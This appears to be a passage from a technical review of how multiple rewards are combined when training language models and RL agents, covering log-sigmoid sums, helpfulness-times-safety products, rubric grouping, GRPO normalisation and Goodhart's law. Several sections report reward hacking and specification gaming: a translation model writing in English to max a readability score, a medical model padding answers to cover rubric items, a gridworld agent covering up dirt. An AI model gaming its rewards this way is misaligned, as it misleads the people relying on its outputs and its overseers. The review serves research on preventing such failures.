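| Lopsided | 45% | 99% | 4.39 | 45% |

The two sums are equal because each reward above the reference is the logarithm of the odds of being preferred, and the odds multiply to 81 in both cases (9 × 9 and 9/11 × 99). Raising the second property from 90% to 99% therefore fully offsets a drop from 90% to 45% on the first.

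Wang and colleagues replace the plain sum with

u = log σ(r₁ − r₁ʳᵉᶠ) + log σ(r₂ − r₂ʳᵉᶠ) + …

Each term is the logarithm of the probability that the answer beats the reference on one property. If the judgements are independent given the prompt and answer, the sum is the logarithm of the probability that the answer is good on every property. Independence is a strong assumption, but the ranking of the two answers in this example doesn't depend on it. However the judgements correlate, the balanced answer is good on both properties at least 80% of the time and the lopsided one at most 45%.

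The transformation also has diminishing returns. With γ = 1, if the probability that an answer is preferred rises from 99% to 99.9%, the answer becomes about ten times as likely under the raw reward, but only 1.01 times as likely under the transformed one.

In the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained a small PaLM 2 model to be both helpful and harmless. An answer counted as a win if a larger, separate reward model scored it above the original model's median on both properties. The transformed sum produced wins more often than the best of nine weighted sums. This was also true when they left the model unchanged and picked the best of up to 191 sampled answers, so the gain didn't depend on the training algorithm.

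The choice of reference value matters as much as the choice of nonlinear function. A Bradley–Terry reward is determined only up to a constant for each prompt, and a nonlinear function is sensitive to that constant, much as Nash welfare is sensitive to each user's zero point. In tests on helpfulness alone, neither subtracting the reference nor applying the log-sigmoid improved results without the other. With several rewards, the references also act as weights, because a property with a low reference soon scores well enough that training concentrates on the others.

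Later work used other transformations. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) drops the logarithm and uses the probability of beating a reference answer, averaged over several references. *Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (2025) takes its transformations from economic utility theory. If a trainer adds probabilities without the logarithm, it is harder to interpret the sum as a measure of whether an answer is good on every count. An answer with probabilities of 99% and 5% gets a higher sum than one with 50% and 50%, although the second is five times as likely to be good on both counts.

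### Multiplying helpfulness by safety

OpenAI's researchers use a plain product. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, score each answer to a safety-related prompt as

r = h · s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A severe violation of the content policy has s = 0, so no amount of helpfulness can make up for it. Under a sum, a fully helpful severe violation would tie with an answer that scores 0.5 on both.

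However, a product treats its two factors alike, so a completely unhelpful refusal scores 0, the same as a severe violation. Yuan and colleagues avoid this by counting safe alternatives and well-explained refusals as helpful. When the safety score is above 0, greater helpfulness can also outweigh a violation. For example, a fully helpful answer with a mild violation (h = 1, s = 0.7) scores 0.7, while a perfectly safe but less helpful one (h = 0.6, s = 1) scores 0.6.

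The product of the scores and the sum of their logarithms rank single answers in the same order, but they can rank policies differently, as with Nash welfare under ESR. The sum of logarithms penalises very low scores more heavily, so a developer who worries most about the worst answers has a reason to prefer it.

In a controlled experiment, Yuan and colleagues compared this training with the older method of teaching the model which requests to refuse. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the new method improved safety where the user's intent was unclear and left it about the same elsewhere. Among safe answers to malicious prompts, helpfulness rose by more than one point on a four-point scale. Human reviewers rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model, and found its answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and less helpful in 30%. These results are good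 evidence for the method as a whole but provide little evidence about multiplication in particular, since the refusal-trained model differed in more than the formula and no version added h and s instead.

### Rubrics: when cheap items outvote the important one

When no program can check an answer, trainers often have another language model judge it against a rubric, a list of criteria. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) describes two ways to get a reward from this. In explicit aggregation, the judge assesses the criteria one by one, and the reward is a weighted sum of its verdicts. In implicit aggregation, the judge sees the whole list and gives a single score.

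*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measured the effect of the weighted sum on medical advice by training Qwen3-4B, a 4-billion-parameter model, on such rubrics. The model was then scored on coverage of detailed rubric items like those used in training, and on appropriateness, using separate criteria written by physicians. Coverage rose, but appropriateness fell by more than half. Told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, including one that the referral shouldn't be buried in text.

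The weighted sum already rewarded this before any training. The paper describes a test in which the original model's answers to 300 cases were edited and rescored. Merely naming an extra rubric item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

The proposed alternative, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies or deciding where to send the patient. A group earns its combined weight only if every criterion in it holds:

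reward = Σ (weight of group k) × (product of the verdicts in group k) / (total weight)

For yes/no verdicts scored 1 or 0, the product equals the minimum, since both are 1 only if every criterion is met. Suppose ten equally weighted criteria fall into groups of three, three and four, and a group adds its weight to the score only if the answer meets all its criteria. An answer that misses one criterion in each of the first two groups and meets the rest scores 0.8 under a plain sum but 0.4 with grouping. A second answer that meets all the criteria in the first two groups but only one in the last scores 0.7 under the sum and 0.6 with grouping, so it ranks below the first answer under the sum but above it with grouping.

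Grouping also changes which improvement raises the reward most. If the model meets two criteria in a group 90% of the time and the third 20%, a small improvement on the third raises the reward 4.5 times as much as the same improvement on either of the others (0.9 × 0.9 against 0.9 × 0.2). If the scores are summed instead, the same improvement raises the reward equally on all three.

| Reward used in training | Appropriateness | Coverage |
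|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 25.3 | 32.0 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score from the judge | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with partial credit for each group | 36.3 | 35.1 |

ProRubric also rewrites each group's description and adds a condition that voids the group, such as delaying urgent care. Grouping alone, with every criterion unchanged, recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness (fourth row), while shortening answers by 42% recovered almost none.

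In the table, partial credit and a single overall score did as well as the strict groups, so what matters seems to be that no criterion is rewarded separately, rather than that scores are multiplied. No version came close to the original model's appropriateness. The group scores are still added together, so a longer answer can still gain points. With the weighted sum, appropriateness fell by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but rose by 16.0 in writing.

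Strictness makes learning harder. When all criteria were in one group, about two thirds of the batches had the same reward for every answer to the prompt, leaving no differences in reward to learn from.

Gates apply the strict rule only to the items that need it. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) keeps a weighted sum but sets it to zero if the answer fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the rubric score by a product of pass/fail checks against known tricks. *SAIL-RL* (2025), which trains models to decide when to reason at length, multiplies its rewards because averaging them let the model make up for poor reasoning with a correct final answer.

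A geometric mean is a softer version. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), a system that ranks lists of items, rescales each objective to run from 0 to 1 among the lists sampled for a request, raises any value below 0.0001 to 0.0001, and takes a weighted geometric mean. The rescaling makes this harsher, because the list that scores worst on an objective gets 0.0001 even if it trails the others only slightly. The paper notes that the geometric mean guarantees neither improvement on every objective nor Pareto optimality.

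Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, treat the pattern of verdicts as evidence about a single underlying quality, an approach also used to score some examinations. Their method scored 1.7 points higher than ordinary training, averaged over four rubric benchmarks. In the standard two-parameter model, though, the estimate of quality depends on the verdicts only through a weighted sum, with more weight on items that better separate good answers from bad. This improves the weights, but passing some items can still make up for failing others.

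### Groups of users who want different things

Sometimes each score represents the preferences of a different group of people. *MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) addresses the problem that a single reward model trained on everyone's choices mostly learns the majority's preferences. When one simulated group outnumbered another by ten to one, the reward model predicted the minority's choices correctly 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing.

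They sort users into groups by their choices, train a reward model for each, and maximise

the minimum, over groups g, of E[r_g(x, y)]

minus the usual KL penalty. At each step, the algorithm finds the group with the lowest expected reward and updates the model towards that group's preferences. This is egalitarian welfare under SER, because the minimum applies to averages over answers. Max-min training can therefore prefer a coin toss between answers that each please only one group to a compromise. A trainer who wants every answer to be acceptable to both groups should apply the minimum to each answer instead (ESR).

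The main test used a 7-billion-parameter model, with GPT-4 simulating the users. The table shows the percentage of comparisons each trained model won against the original model, judged first by the majority's preferences and then by the minority's.

| Pair of groups | Single reward, 10:1 | Single reward, 1:1 | Max-min |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 55.1 / 45.1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 57.5 / 60.0 |
| Second | 54.0 / 46.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 |
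| Third | 56.0 / 45.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 | 57.8 / 55.6 |

The max-min models seem to have been trained on evenly split groups, so the middle column, where the advantage is small, is the fairer comparison. With 50 test prompts, each percentage has a standard error of about 7 points. All three pairs show a gain, but the experiment can't establish its size.

*MPO* (2025) relates max-min training to the weighted sum. The weights keep changing, as in the two-player game that Zahavy and colleagues describe, and here they shift to whichever group is worst off.

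A model that knows something about its user doesn't have to give everyone the same mixture of answers. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, train one policy that takes the user's group memberships as input, where groups may overlap. For every group at once, they bound the distortion, the ratio between the average utility of the best single mixture for that group and what the group actually gets. As data accumulates, the bound approaches

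(β/2)·(e^β + 1)/(e^β − 1)

where β measures how reliably people choose the option they like more. The bound is about 1.08 for β = 1 and 2.5 for β = 5. It grows with β because perfectly reliable choices reveal which option a person prefers but not by how much. In a test on people's ratings of four coffees, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08, against 1.28 for a method that ignored groups. That group therefore got about 93% of its benchmark instead of 78%.

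### Normalise then add, or add then normalise

Even a plain weighted sum can stop being one during training. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a widely used algorithm, samples several answers to the same prompt and gives each one an advantage:

advantage = (reward − group average) / (group standard deviation)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. With several rewards, the usual practice is to add them and normalise the sum to get the advantage. Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) prove in *MO-GRPO* that, for uncorrelated rewards, each reward's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by that of the sum. If two such rewards have standard deviations of 1 and 5, the correlations are 0.20 and 0.98, so training almost ignores the first.

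Their remedy is to normalise each reward separately and then add them, which makes both correlations 0.71. They tested it on translation into Japanese, with one reward for accuracy and one for readability. Under the usual order, which adds the rewards before normalising, a Llama model's readability score rose from 0.67 to 0.90 while its accuracy score fell from 0.65 to 0.60. In one example it scored 0.99 for readability by writing in English. With separate normalisation, readability reached 0.69 and accuracy 0.66. A judge not used in training preferred those translations to the original model's 69% of the time, compared with 36% for the usual order.

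Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, also normalise each reward separately before adding them, then normalise the sum over the whole batch to keep its scale steady. They argue that the usual order, adding before normalising, discards information. With two answers and two yes/no rewards, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same advantages as totals of 0 and 2, about −0.71 and 0.71. Normalising each reward separately doubles the advantages in the second case. *BalCapRL* (2026) proves more generally that adding first hides any difference between answers with equal sums.

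Whether that is a loss depends on what the designer wants, since a designer who really means the sum should treat equal sums equally. Separate normalisation replaces the stated weights with others, as this group of four answers shows:

| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 | Answer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First reward | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second reward | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Advantage, adding first | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
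| Advantage, normalising first | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.37 | −1.37 |

Answer 1 gains because its success is rarer, so dividing by the standard deviation multiplies the first reward by 2 and the second by only 1.73.

When rewards are yes/no and groups are large, normalising each reward before summing weights the gradient of pᵢ, the probability that an answer to the prompt earns reward i, by 1/√(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)). This weight is the slope of 2·arcsin(√pᵢ), so training performs gradient ascent on the sum of 2·arcsin(√pᵢ) over all rewards. This objective is a nonlinear function of averages, as in SER, although each answer's score is a plain sum. The weight is 2 at a pass rate of 50% and 4.6 at 5% or 95%, so a criterion that nearly every answer meets can count more than twice as much as one that half of them meet.

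Liu and colleagues compared the two orders on mathematics problems, with one reward for a correct answer and one for staying under 4,000 tokens. Across three models and five benchmarks, separate normalisation produced fewer overlong answers in all 15 cases. Accuracy was higher in ten, equal in one and lower in four. The largest accuracy gain was on AIME, a mathematics competition, where a 1.5-billion-parameter model scored 29.4% with separate normalisation and 23.1% with the other order, though it had scored 29.8% before training. On a task that involved calling software tools, separate normalisation raised average accuracy over five runs from 30.2% to 32.8%. Omitting the division by the standard deviation gave worse results on this task, and the model never learned the required format.

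Halving the weight on length barely changed how often answers were too long, because length was so much easier to learn than mathematics. A gate that gave the length reward only for correct answers worked better. With the gate, AIME accuracy for a 7-billion-parameter model rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, though the share of overlong answers also rose, from 0.2% to 12.3%. *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports a similar result for one of its two models, where putting extra weight on a quality didn't improve that quality.

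Dividing by the spread causes another problem when the spread is mostly noise. *RAGEN-2* (2026) shows that the error in GRPO's updates is inversely proportional to the variance of the reward within a group. Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a related problem with rubric scores in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*. They measured how far a judge's score for each criterion rises when an answer truly meets it. The rise differed widely between criteria, so equal weights didn't give equal influence. Yet when they used the true labels to make every rise the same, the share of groups ranked entirely correctly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%, partly because dividing by a small rise magnifies the noise in that criterion. Their own method keeps the original scale and clips extreme scores to limit how much any one criterion can contribute, and it ranked answers best among the methods they compared.

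Other researchers have adopted GDPO, for example to train models that search for information (*Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging*, 2026) and modify molecules (*C-MORAL*, 2026). *CorrGRPO* (2026) adds a correction for correlated rewards and reports that it is compatible with GDPO but doesn't always improve on it.

### Training for the best of k answers

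If a program can check the answers, a user may sample k of them and keep the best. The matching objective is an aggregator over several trajectories:

E[max(R(y₁), …, R(yₖ))]

For answers that are simply right or wrong, with probability p of being right, this is pass@k, the chance that at least one is right:

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The function is concave in p, and its slope, k(1 − p)ᵏ⁻¹, determines how much weight each problem gets in training. With k = 8, the weight is about 5.6 for a problem the model solves 5% of the time and 0.06 for one it solves half the time. Training therefore puts little weight on problems that are already likely to yield at least one good answer.

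*Pass@K Policy Optimization* (2025) reports that this objective helps a model solve more problems by keeping its answers varied. On a single prompt, the policy with the highest p is best for every k, so variety helps only when the model is uncertain which method a problem needs. Suppose method A solves 60% of problems, method B solves the other 40%, and the model can't distinguish the two kinds.

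| Training target | Share of answers that use method A | Solved with one try | Solved with two tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| One try | 100% | 60% | 60% |
| Best of two | 60% | 52% | 76% |

With eight tries, the best share for method A is about 51%, but this share lowers the success rate on a single try. Best-of-k training is therefore a poor choice for a chatbot whose users see one answer. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyses the general conflict between success over several tries and success on one. The conflict arises because all prompts share the model's parameters, so an update that favours hard prompts can make the model worse at the others.

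As with other concave functions of averages, putting an estimated p into the formula gives a biased result. If 2 of 16 sampled answers are right and k = 4, the plug-in formula gives 0.41. The unbiased estimate is 0.45, the share of all sets of four drawn from the 16 answers that contain a right one. *POPE* (2026) uses this estimator in experiments on hard reasoning problems. For rewards that aren't just right or wrong, *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) finds that earlier estimators can overstate advantages, and derives one whose advantages average zero.

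### What laboratories say they use

OpenAI says it incorporated safe-completion training, which rewards the product of helpfulness and safety, into GPT-5. In its comparison of released models, GPT-5 Thinking gave safe answers more often than the refusal-trained o3, by 9 percentage points on prompts with unclear intent and 10 on malicious ones. Those models differ in many other ways, so the controlled experiment is better evidence about the method. Yuan and colleagues also cite Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which describes preferring answers that are both within policy and more helpful. They interpret this as balancing the two aims without explicitly optimising a combined score.

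Liu and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3.2 normalises rewards with a version of GRPO that subtracts the group average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. This preserves the designer's weights, along with any imbalance in the rewards' scales. NVIDIA developed GDPO and has released code for three training libraries, but the published experiments use small open models from Alibaba and DeepSeek.

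## Does concave aggregation prevent over-optimising one objective?

Training against a score that only approximates what people want often improves the real outcome for a while and then makes it worse. Researchers call this over-optimisation. It is an instance of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Some researchers hope that a concave aggregator over several objectives can guard against it. Their argument has three steps:

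1. Much of the harm comes from pushing one measured objective very far while others collapse.
2. Under a concave aggregator, further gains in the leading objective add little to the score, and losses in a lagging one cost a lot.
3. The policy with the highest score therefore keeps the objectives in balance.

In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) observe that ethical, legal and safety frameworks for AI all involve weighing factors that can conflict. They propose representing utility as a vector and choosing actions with a nonlinear rule. Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021) relate this approach to Goodhart's law in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*. They argue that no single measure comes under too much optimisation pressure if the measures are fairly uncorrelated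 and the aggregator lets none of them dominate.

"Soft maximin" is their name for functions between a sum and a minimum. The one that did best in their tests transforms each objective's value x and adds up the results:

f(x) = ln(x + 1) if x is above 0, and 1 − e^(−x) otherwise

Suppose two objectives start at zero. If one loses 1, the other has to gain 4.6 to make up for it. A loss of 2 requires a gain of 594, and a loss of 3 requires a gain of about 190 million. The second step of the argument clearly holds for this function.

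The third step depends on what "balance" means. Suppose an agent has 10 units of a resource to divide between two objectives, one needing 0.01 units of the resource for each unit of the objective and the other needing 1. An agent that maximises the sum of the objectives' logarithms uses half the resource on each and ends with 500 and 5. An agent that maximises the minimum ends with about 9.9 of each. If the harm comes from the absolute amount of the leading objective, the logarithm barely limits it.

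### Objectives missing from the vector

No aggregator can protect something that isn't among its inputs. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) analyse how much harm such an omission can do. In their model, a person's utility U rises with each of L attributes of the world. Resources are limited, so a state s is feasible only if C(s) ≤ 0, where C also rises with each attribute. Each attribute has a minimum value. The agent is given a proxy to increase as far as possible. This proxy is a continuous function that leaves out at least one attribute and rises with each attribute it includes.

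If the world settles into a final state, every attribute that the proxy omits ends at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could lower it further and use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes. That minimum may still be tolerable.

The main theorem assumes that, for every utility level u, the feasible states with utility at least u form a compact (closed and bounded) set. Then, for any such proxy and any u, however low, fully optimising the proxy drives utility to u or below if the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough. Conversely, if the set isn't compact for some u, this guarantee fails for at least one proxy.

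The theorem has no condition on the proxy's curvature, so it covers concave proxies too. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate their model with a recommender system that affects advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the system starts at (1, 1, 7, 7), no attribute can fall below zero, and the proxy includes only revenue and engagement.

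| State | Utility | Sum of the two measured attributes | Their product |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 7, 7), the start | 16 | 2 | 1 |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | 20 | 10 | 25 |
| (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), the end | 14.1 | 14.1 | 50 |

Maximising the sum, the product or the minimum of the measured attributes leads to the same final state. In that state, revenue and engagement are perfectly balanced, but diversity and well-being are at zero.

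Diminishing returns in the person's utility are a reason to use a concave aggregator, but they also make it more dangerous to leave an attribute out of the proxy. Suppose two attributes satisfy x + y ≤ 10 and the proxy includes only x. If utility is x + y, the agent can lower y indefinitely to raise x without any loss, since the total stays at 10. The set of good states is unbounded, so the theorem doesn't apply. If utility is −e^(−x) − e^(−y), it is almost zero at (5, 5) but about −148 at (15, −5), and it keeps falling as y does.

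Designers can add the missing objectives. *Scalar reward is not enough for aligned AGI* recommends rewarding other objectives alongside the primary one, because maximising a simple objective without limit is dangerous. This defends the first step of the argument, but only for harms that someone has thought of and can measure. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider a complete list impractical, if not impossible.

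They propose two other remedies. The first is for the agent to hold every unmeasured attribute at its current level. If the proxy agrees with the person's utility on the remaining attributes, any gain in the proxy is then a gain in the person's utility, whatever the proxy's curvature. The second is for the person to keep updating the proxy to include the attributes that currently matter most relative to the resources they use. In the example, those attributes are initially revenue and engagement, and the person should stop or redirect the agent when it reaches (5, 5, 5, 5). The proof that updating works assumes that the agent doesn't waste resources, that it changes the world slowly enough for the person to react, and that the person's utility is concave, which makes each proxy concave too.

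Even the minimum, the strictest aggregator, cannot penalise flaws that none of its component scores measure. The *KuaiRP Series Role-playing Models Technical Report* (2026) describes training on the minimum of three yes/no scores, for format, length and diversity. A reply that passes all three gets the full reward, however good or bad it is in other respects.

### Errors in the measured scores

Aggregating by the minimum rewards an agent only for raising the lowest score, which may be low only because of a measurement error. Suppose an agent divides 10 units of effort between two objectives, each unit raises its objective by 1, and the designer wants an even split. The table shows the true totals if the score for the second objective is wrong.

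| Error in the second score | Agent maximises the minimum | Agent maximises the product |
|---|---|---|
| None | (5, 5) | (5, 5) |
| Reads 2 too low | (4, 6) | (4, 6) |
| Reads 2 too high | (6, 4) | (6, 4) |
| Reads half the true value | (3.3, 6.7) | (5, 5) |

The product's scale invariance protects it only when the score is half the true value. A score that is too high is more worrying, because both agents then neglect an objective that appears to be doing well.

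Stronger optimisation makes such errors more harmful. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that the effect of an imperfect reward grows exponentially as the penalty for moving away from the original model shrinks. This is because the best policy contains the factor e^(u/γ), where u is an answer's score and γ is the strength of the penalty. If an answer's score is too high by 1, the answer becomes 2.7 times too likely relative to the others when γ is 1, and 148 times when γ is 0.2.

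Concavity reduces the effect of some reward errors. With a log-sigmoid transformation and γ = 0.2, an error that raises a reward from 4 to 5 above the reference makes the answer only 1.06 times as likely as it should be. But an error that raises a reward from 5 below the reference to 4 below makes it 140 times as likely as it should be. The transformation therefore protects against exaggerated high scores, but gives almost no protection against errors at the low end, where the function is steep.

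The minimum is better applied to several estimates of the same objective. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2024) trains several reward models and optimises a conservative combination of their scores, such as the lowest. When the lowest score is used, an error raises an answer's reward only if every model makes it. In the paper's experiments with PPO, conservative combinations always reduced over-optimisation and outperformed a single reward model. Adding a small KL penalty prevented over-optimisation without reducing performance.

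This makes the second step more reliable, because a measured gain is more likely to be real. It can't help with a mistake that all the models share. It also works for a different reason than a minimum over objectives does. When two estimates of helpfulness disagree, at least one must be wrong, whereas helpfulness and safety can differ even if both scores are correct.

### A disaster that the totals hide

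If an aggregator is concave in whole-trajectory totals, a trajectory with a terrible step can still score well when other steps make up the loss. Suppose a delivery robot earns one safety point for each uneventful step and loses 40 points in a step where it injures someone. It can work carefully for 100 steps, or work faster and injure one person.

| Policy | Safety total | Deliveries | Sum | Product | Minimum |
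|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 100 | 50 | 150 | 5,000 | 50 |
| Fast, with one injury | 59 | 90 | 149 | 5,310 | 59 |

The plain sum favours the careful policy, but the product and the minimum both favour the policy that causes the injury. The careful policy scores higher on safety than on any other objective, so a concave aggregator favours trading some of that safety for deliveries.

The designer can avoid this by limiting harm at each step instead of adding it to a total. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018) argues that blocking unacceptable actions can work better than a large negative reward, because larger rewards later could compensate for the penalty. But people must then know which actions can lead to unacceptable outcomes. With such a block, the second step of the argument only has to hold for quantities that add up over time.

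### Soft maximin in four grid worlds

Smith and colleagues tested their functions in four small grid worlds. Each has one reward for completing a task and another for avoiding side effects. In two, the agent delivers bottles and may drop one if it carries two at once. Dropped bottles break in one version, and the agent can pick them up in the other. In Sokoban, the agent has to move a box out of its way without pushing it into a corner, and in Doors it should close the doors it opens.

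They compared their functions with thresholded lexicographic ordering, which here gives the side-effect objective priority up to its threshold. The table shows the average score during 5,000 training episodes on a measure that combines task performance and side effects. The first number in each cell is for the split function above, and the second is for the threshold method.

| World | Original rewards | Side-effect reward divided by 100 | Side-effect reward multiplied by 100 |
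|---|---|---|---|
| Breakable bottles | 5.57 / 2.55 | 0.03 / 1.67 | −4.33 / −0.21 |
| Unbreakable bottles | 27.44 / 26.40 | 28.93 / 28.76 | 16.39 / 17.02 |
| Doors | 4.31 / 4.51 | −0.93 / −0.79 | 2.98 / 2.06 |
| Sokoban | 11.06 / 10.91 | −15.22 / −14.76 | 2.97 / 10.67 |

With the original rewards, the split function clearly led only in the world with breakable bottles, and by the end of training the best of the new functions and the threshold method were almost equal. When the side-effect reward was 100 times smaller, both methods did badly in Doors and Sokoban.

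Multiplying the task reward by 100 hardly affected the split function, which scored 5.38, 27.11, 4.94 and 10.86 in the four worlds. This is good evidence for the second step, since very large gains didn't outweigh the side effects. But too much concavity can be a problem. A variant that uses 1 − e^(−x) for gains as well as losses gives almost no weight to gains above 1. When the task reward was increased, its score fell from 4.61 to −16.27 in the world with breakable bottles and from 3.20 to −27.93 in Doors.

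These tests don't show that concavity is necessary. In Doors, the correct route takes eight moves, and leaving the doors open saves two. A weighted sum would also choose the correct route if the penalty for an open door were larger than the penalty for two moves, but the comparison doesn't include one. The tests also don't provide direct evidence about Goodhart's law, because the agent receives a reward for every side effect that counts in the evaluation.

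The split function is sensitive to units because its curve has a fixed scale. A gain of 594 is needed to offset a loss of 2, but if the designer records both objectives in units ten times larger, the loss becomes 0.2 and the gain needed is 0.25, or 2.5 in the old units. Smith and colleagues suggest rescaling each objective so that its average distance from zero is 1. That would remove the dependence on units, but it would also make an objective that hardly varies count as much as one that varies widely. The designer would still have to choose the zero point, which determines what counts as a loss.

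Smith and colleagues also discuss what happens with many objectives. If an action has a 10% chance of scoring below zero on each of 30 independent objectives, it has only about a 4% chance of scoring zero or above on all of them. An agent that maximises the minimum score would then usually prefer to do nothing. They propose that the agent ask a person for help whenever the concave aggregator rejects an action that a sum would have chosen and there is no other usable plan. This defends a weaker form of the third step, in which the aggregator only has to flag cases where the right balance is in doubt, rather than find that balance by itself.

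### Stopping before a score becomes misleading

Under an increasing concave function, further gains add less and less reward but never reduce it. Suppose each of two scores contributes x − x²/10 to real quality, which peaks at x = 5 and falls to zero at x = 10. An agent that maximises the product of the scores with 20 units of effort will choose (10, 10), which is balanced but has a real quality of zero. If the aggregator instead adds up min(x, 5) for each score, the agent has no reason to go past (5, 5), where real quality is highest. Both aggregators are concave when the scores sum to 20, but only the second becomes flat where real quality peaks.

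Moskovitz, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, tried to find that point by experiment. They trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to continue everyday conversations. They scored each reply on how closely its wording matched a reference reply and, separately, on whether it had the same intent, such as asking a question. They used an average of other text metrics to measure real quality.

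When they trained on either score alone, quality rose and then fell. They call a score's value at peak quality its proxy point. The best pair of values for the two scores together differed from the two separate proxy points. They attribute this to correlation between the scores. The correlation matters for the argument about Goodhart's law because Smith and colleagues assume the measures are fairly uncorrelated.

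The most successful method kept the model as close as possible to the original while requiring each score to equal its proxy point. Its Lagrange multipliers could become negative, so training pushed a score back down if it overshot, which no increasing aggregator can do. The method achieved higher quality than standard training with fixed weights. Both had ten preliminary runs, which standard training used to choose its weights and the constrained method used to find the proxy points. The constrained method was also more stable when training lasted three times as long.

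Setting the targets 10% too high or 10% too low gave worse results. Caps can therefore make the third step work, but only if the designer knows quite accurately where to put them. Moskovitz and colleagues acknowledge that this requires some access to the true measure of quality. They also developed a version that searches for the targets during a single run, which saves computation but still needs that measure. The experiment used one small model, two scores and an automatic substitute for human judgement, so it shows that the idea can work, but not how well it works for large models.

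*Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) adapts the method to a single reward model and uses it as a baseline. It finds the proxy point by comparing that model's scores with those of a "gold" model that stands in for human judgement.

Constraints can also help when a good policy and a bad one earn the same proxy reward. In *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026), an agent trained only on a proxy reward learned to cover dirt up, while a second agent trained with a constraint never did so in its final run. Both earned a proxy reward of 23, so no function of that reward alone, concave or not, could have distinguished the two policies. Out of a possible true reward of 4, the first agent earned 0 and the constrained agent earned 2. The constrained agent also trained for 800 episodes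 and the other for only 500, so the constraint may not explain the whole difference.

### Language models with several bounded goals

A concave score also has to influence the system's behaviour. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025), in *BioBlue*, tested this by giving two language models simple, long-running control tasks in text form. At every step, the model saw the current quantities and the rewards for its last action. These rewards had the right shape, either falling on both sides of a target or rising by less and less. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, summarise the results:

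| Task | What the models did |
|---|---|
| Keep one quantity near a target | Both largely succeeded |
| Keep two independent quantities near their targets | Both often pushed one far past its target, and sometimes neglected the other |
| Collect two goods with diminishing returns | Both often collected one and ignored the other, but did much better when told to balance them |
| Harvest a resource that regrows | One harvested too little and the other too much, though it didn't exhaust the resource |

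The failures usually came after a period of correct behaviour, when the model's context window was still far from full. In the task with two targets, one model began increasing its consumption at every step, although this lowered its reward. Pihlakas and colleagues point to a similar pattern in Vending-Bench, a simulated vending-machine business, where breakdowns were not clearly linked to a full context window.

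These results show that describing a concave goal to a model, even with feedback at every step, isn't enough to make it behave in a balanced way. They don't contradict the third step, which concerns the policy that maximises a concave score, because the models had not been trained on these scores and their behaviour was far from optimal.

Pihlakas and colleagues suggest that the failures may come from training, where developers may combine rewards linearly and so teach a model to pursue one objective at the expense of others. They note that a 2022 paper from Anthropic used a linear weighting of helpfulness and harmlessness. If this explanation is right, the results would support concave aggregation, but the experiment doesn't test it because it includes no model trained with a concave aggregator. Pihlakas and colleagues also offer a simpler explanation, that the models increasingly copied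 their own recent actions. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same scores, one with a sum and one with a concave function, and give both the same tasks. The two models in the experiment date from 2025 at the latest, so failure rates may be quite different for current models.

Pihlakas and colleagues favour homeostatic goals, which have a target range, because too much is then as bad as too little. These goals support the third step better than diminishing returns do, since an agent at its target gains nothing by going further. They still leave some incentive for extreme behaviour if the quantity fluctuates. When the penalty is the squared distance from the target, an agent whose average is exactly right still has an expected penalty equal to the variance. It can keep reducing this penalty by gaining more control over whatever causes the fluctuations, and the aggregator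 doesn't limit how far it goes unless the vector also includes the side effects of that control.
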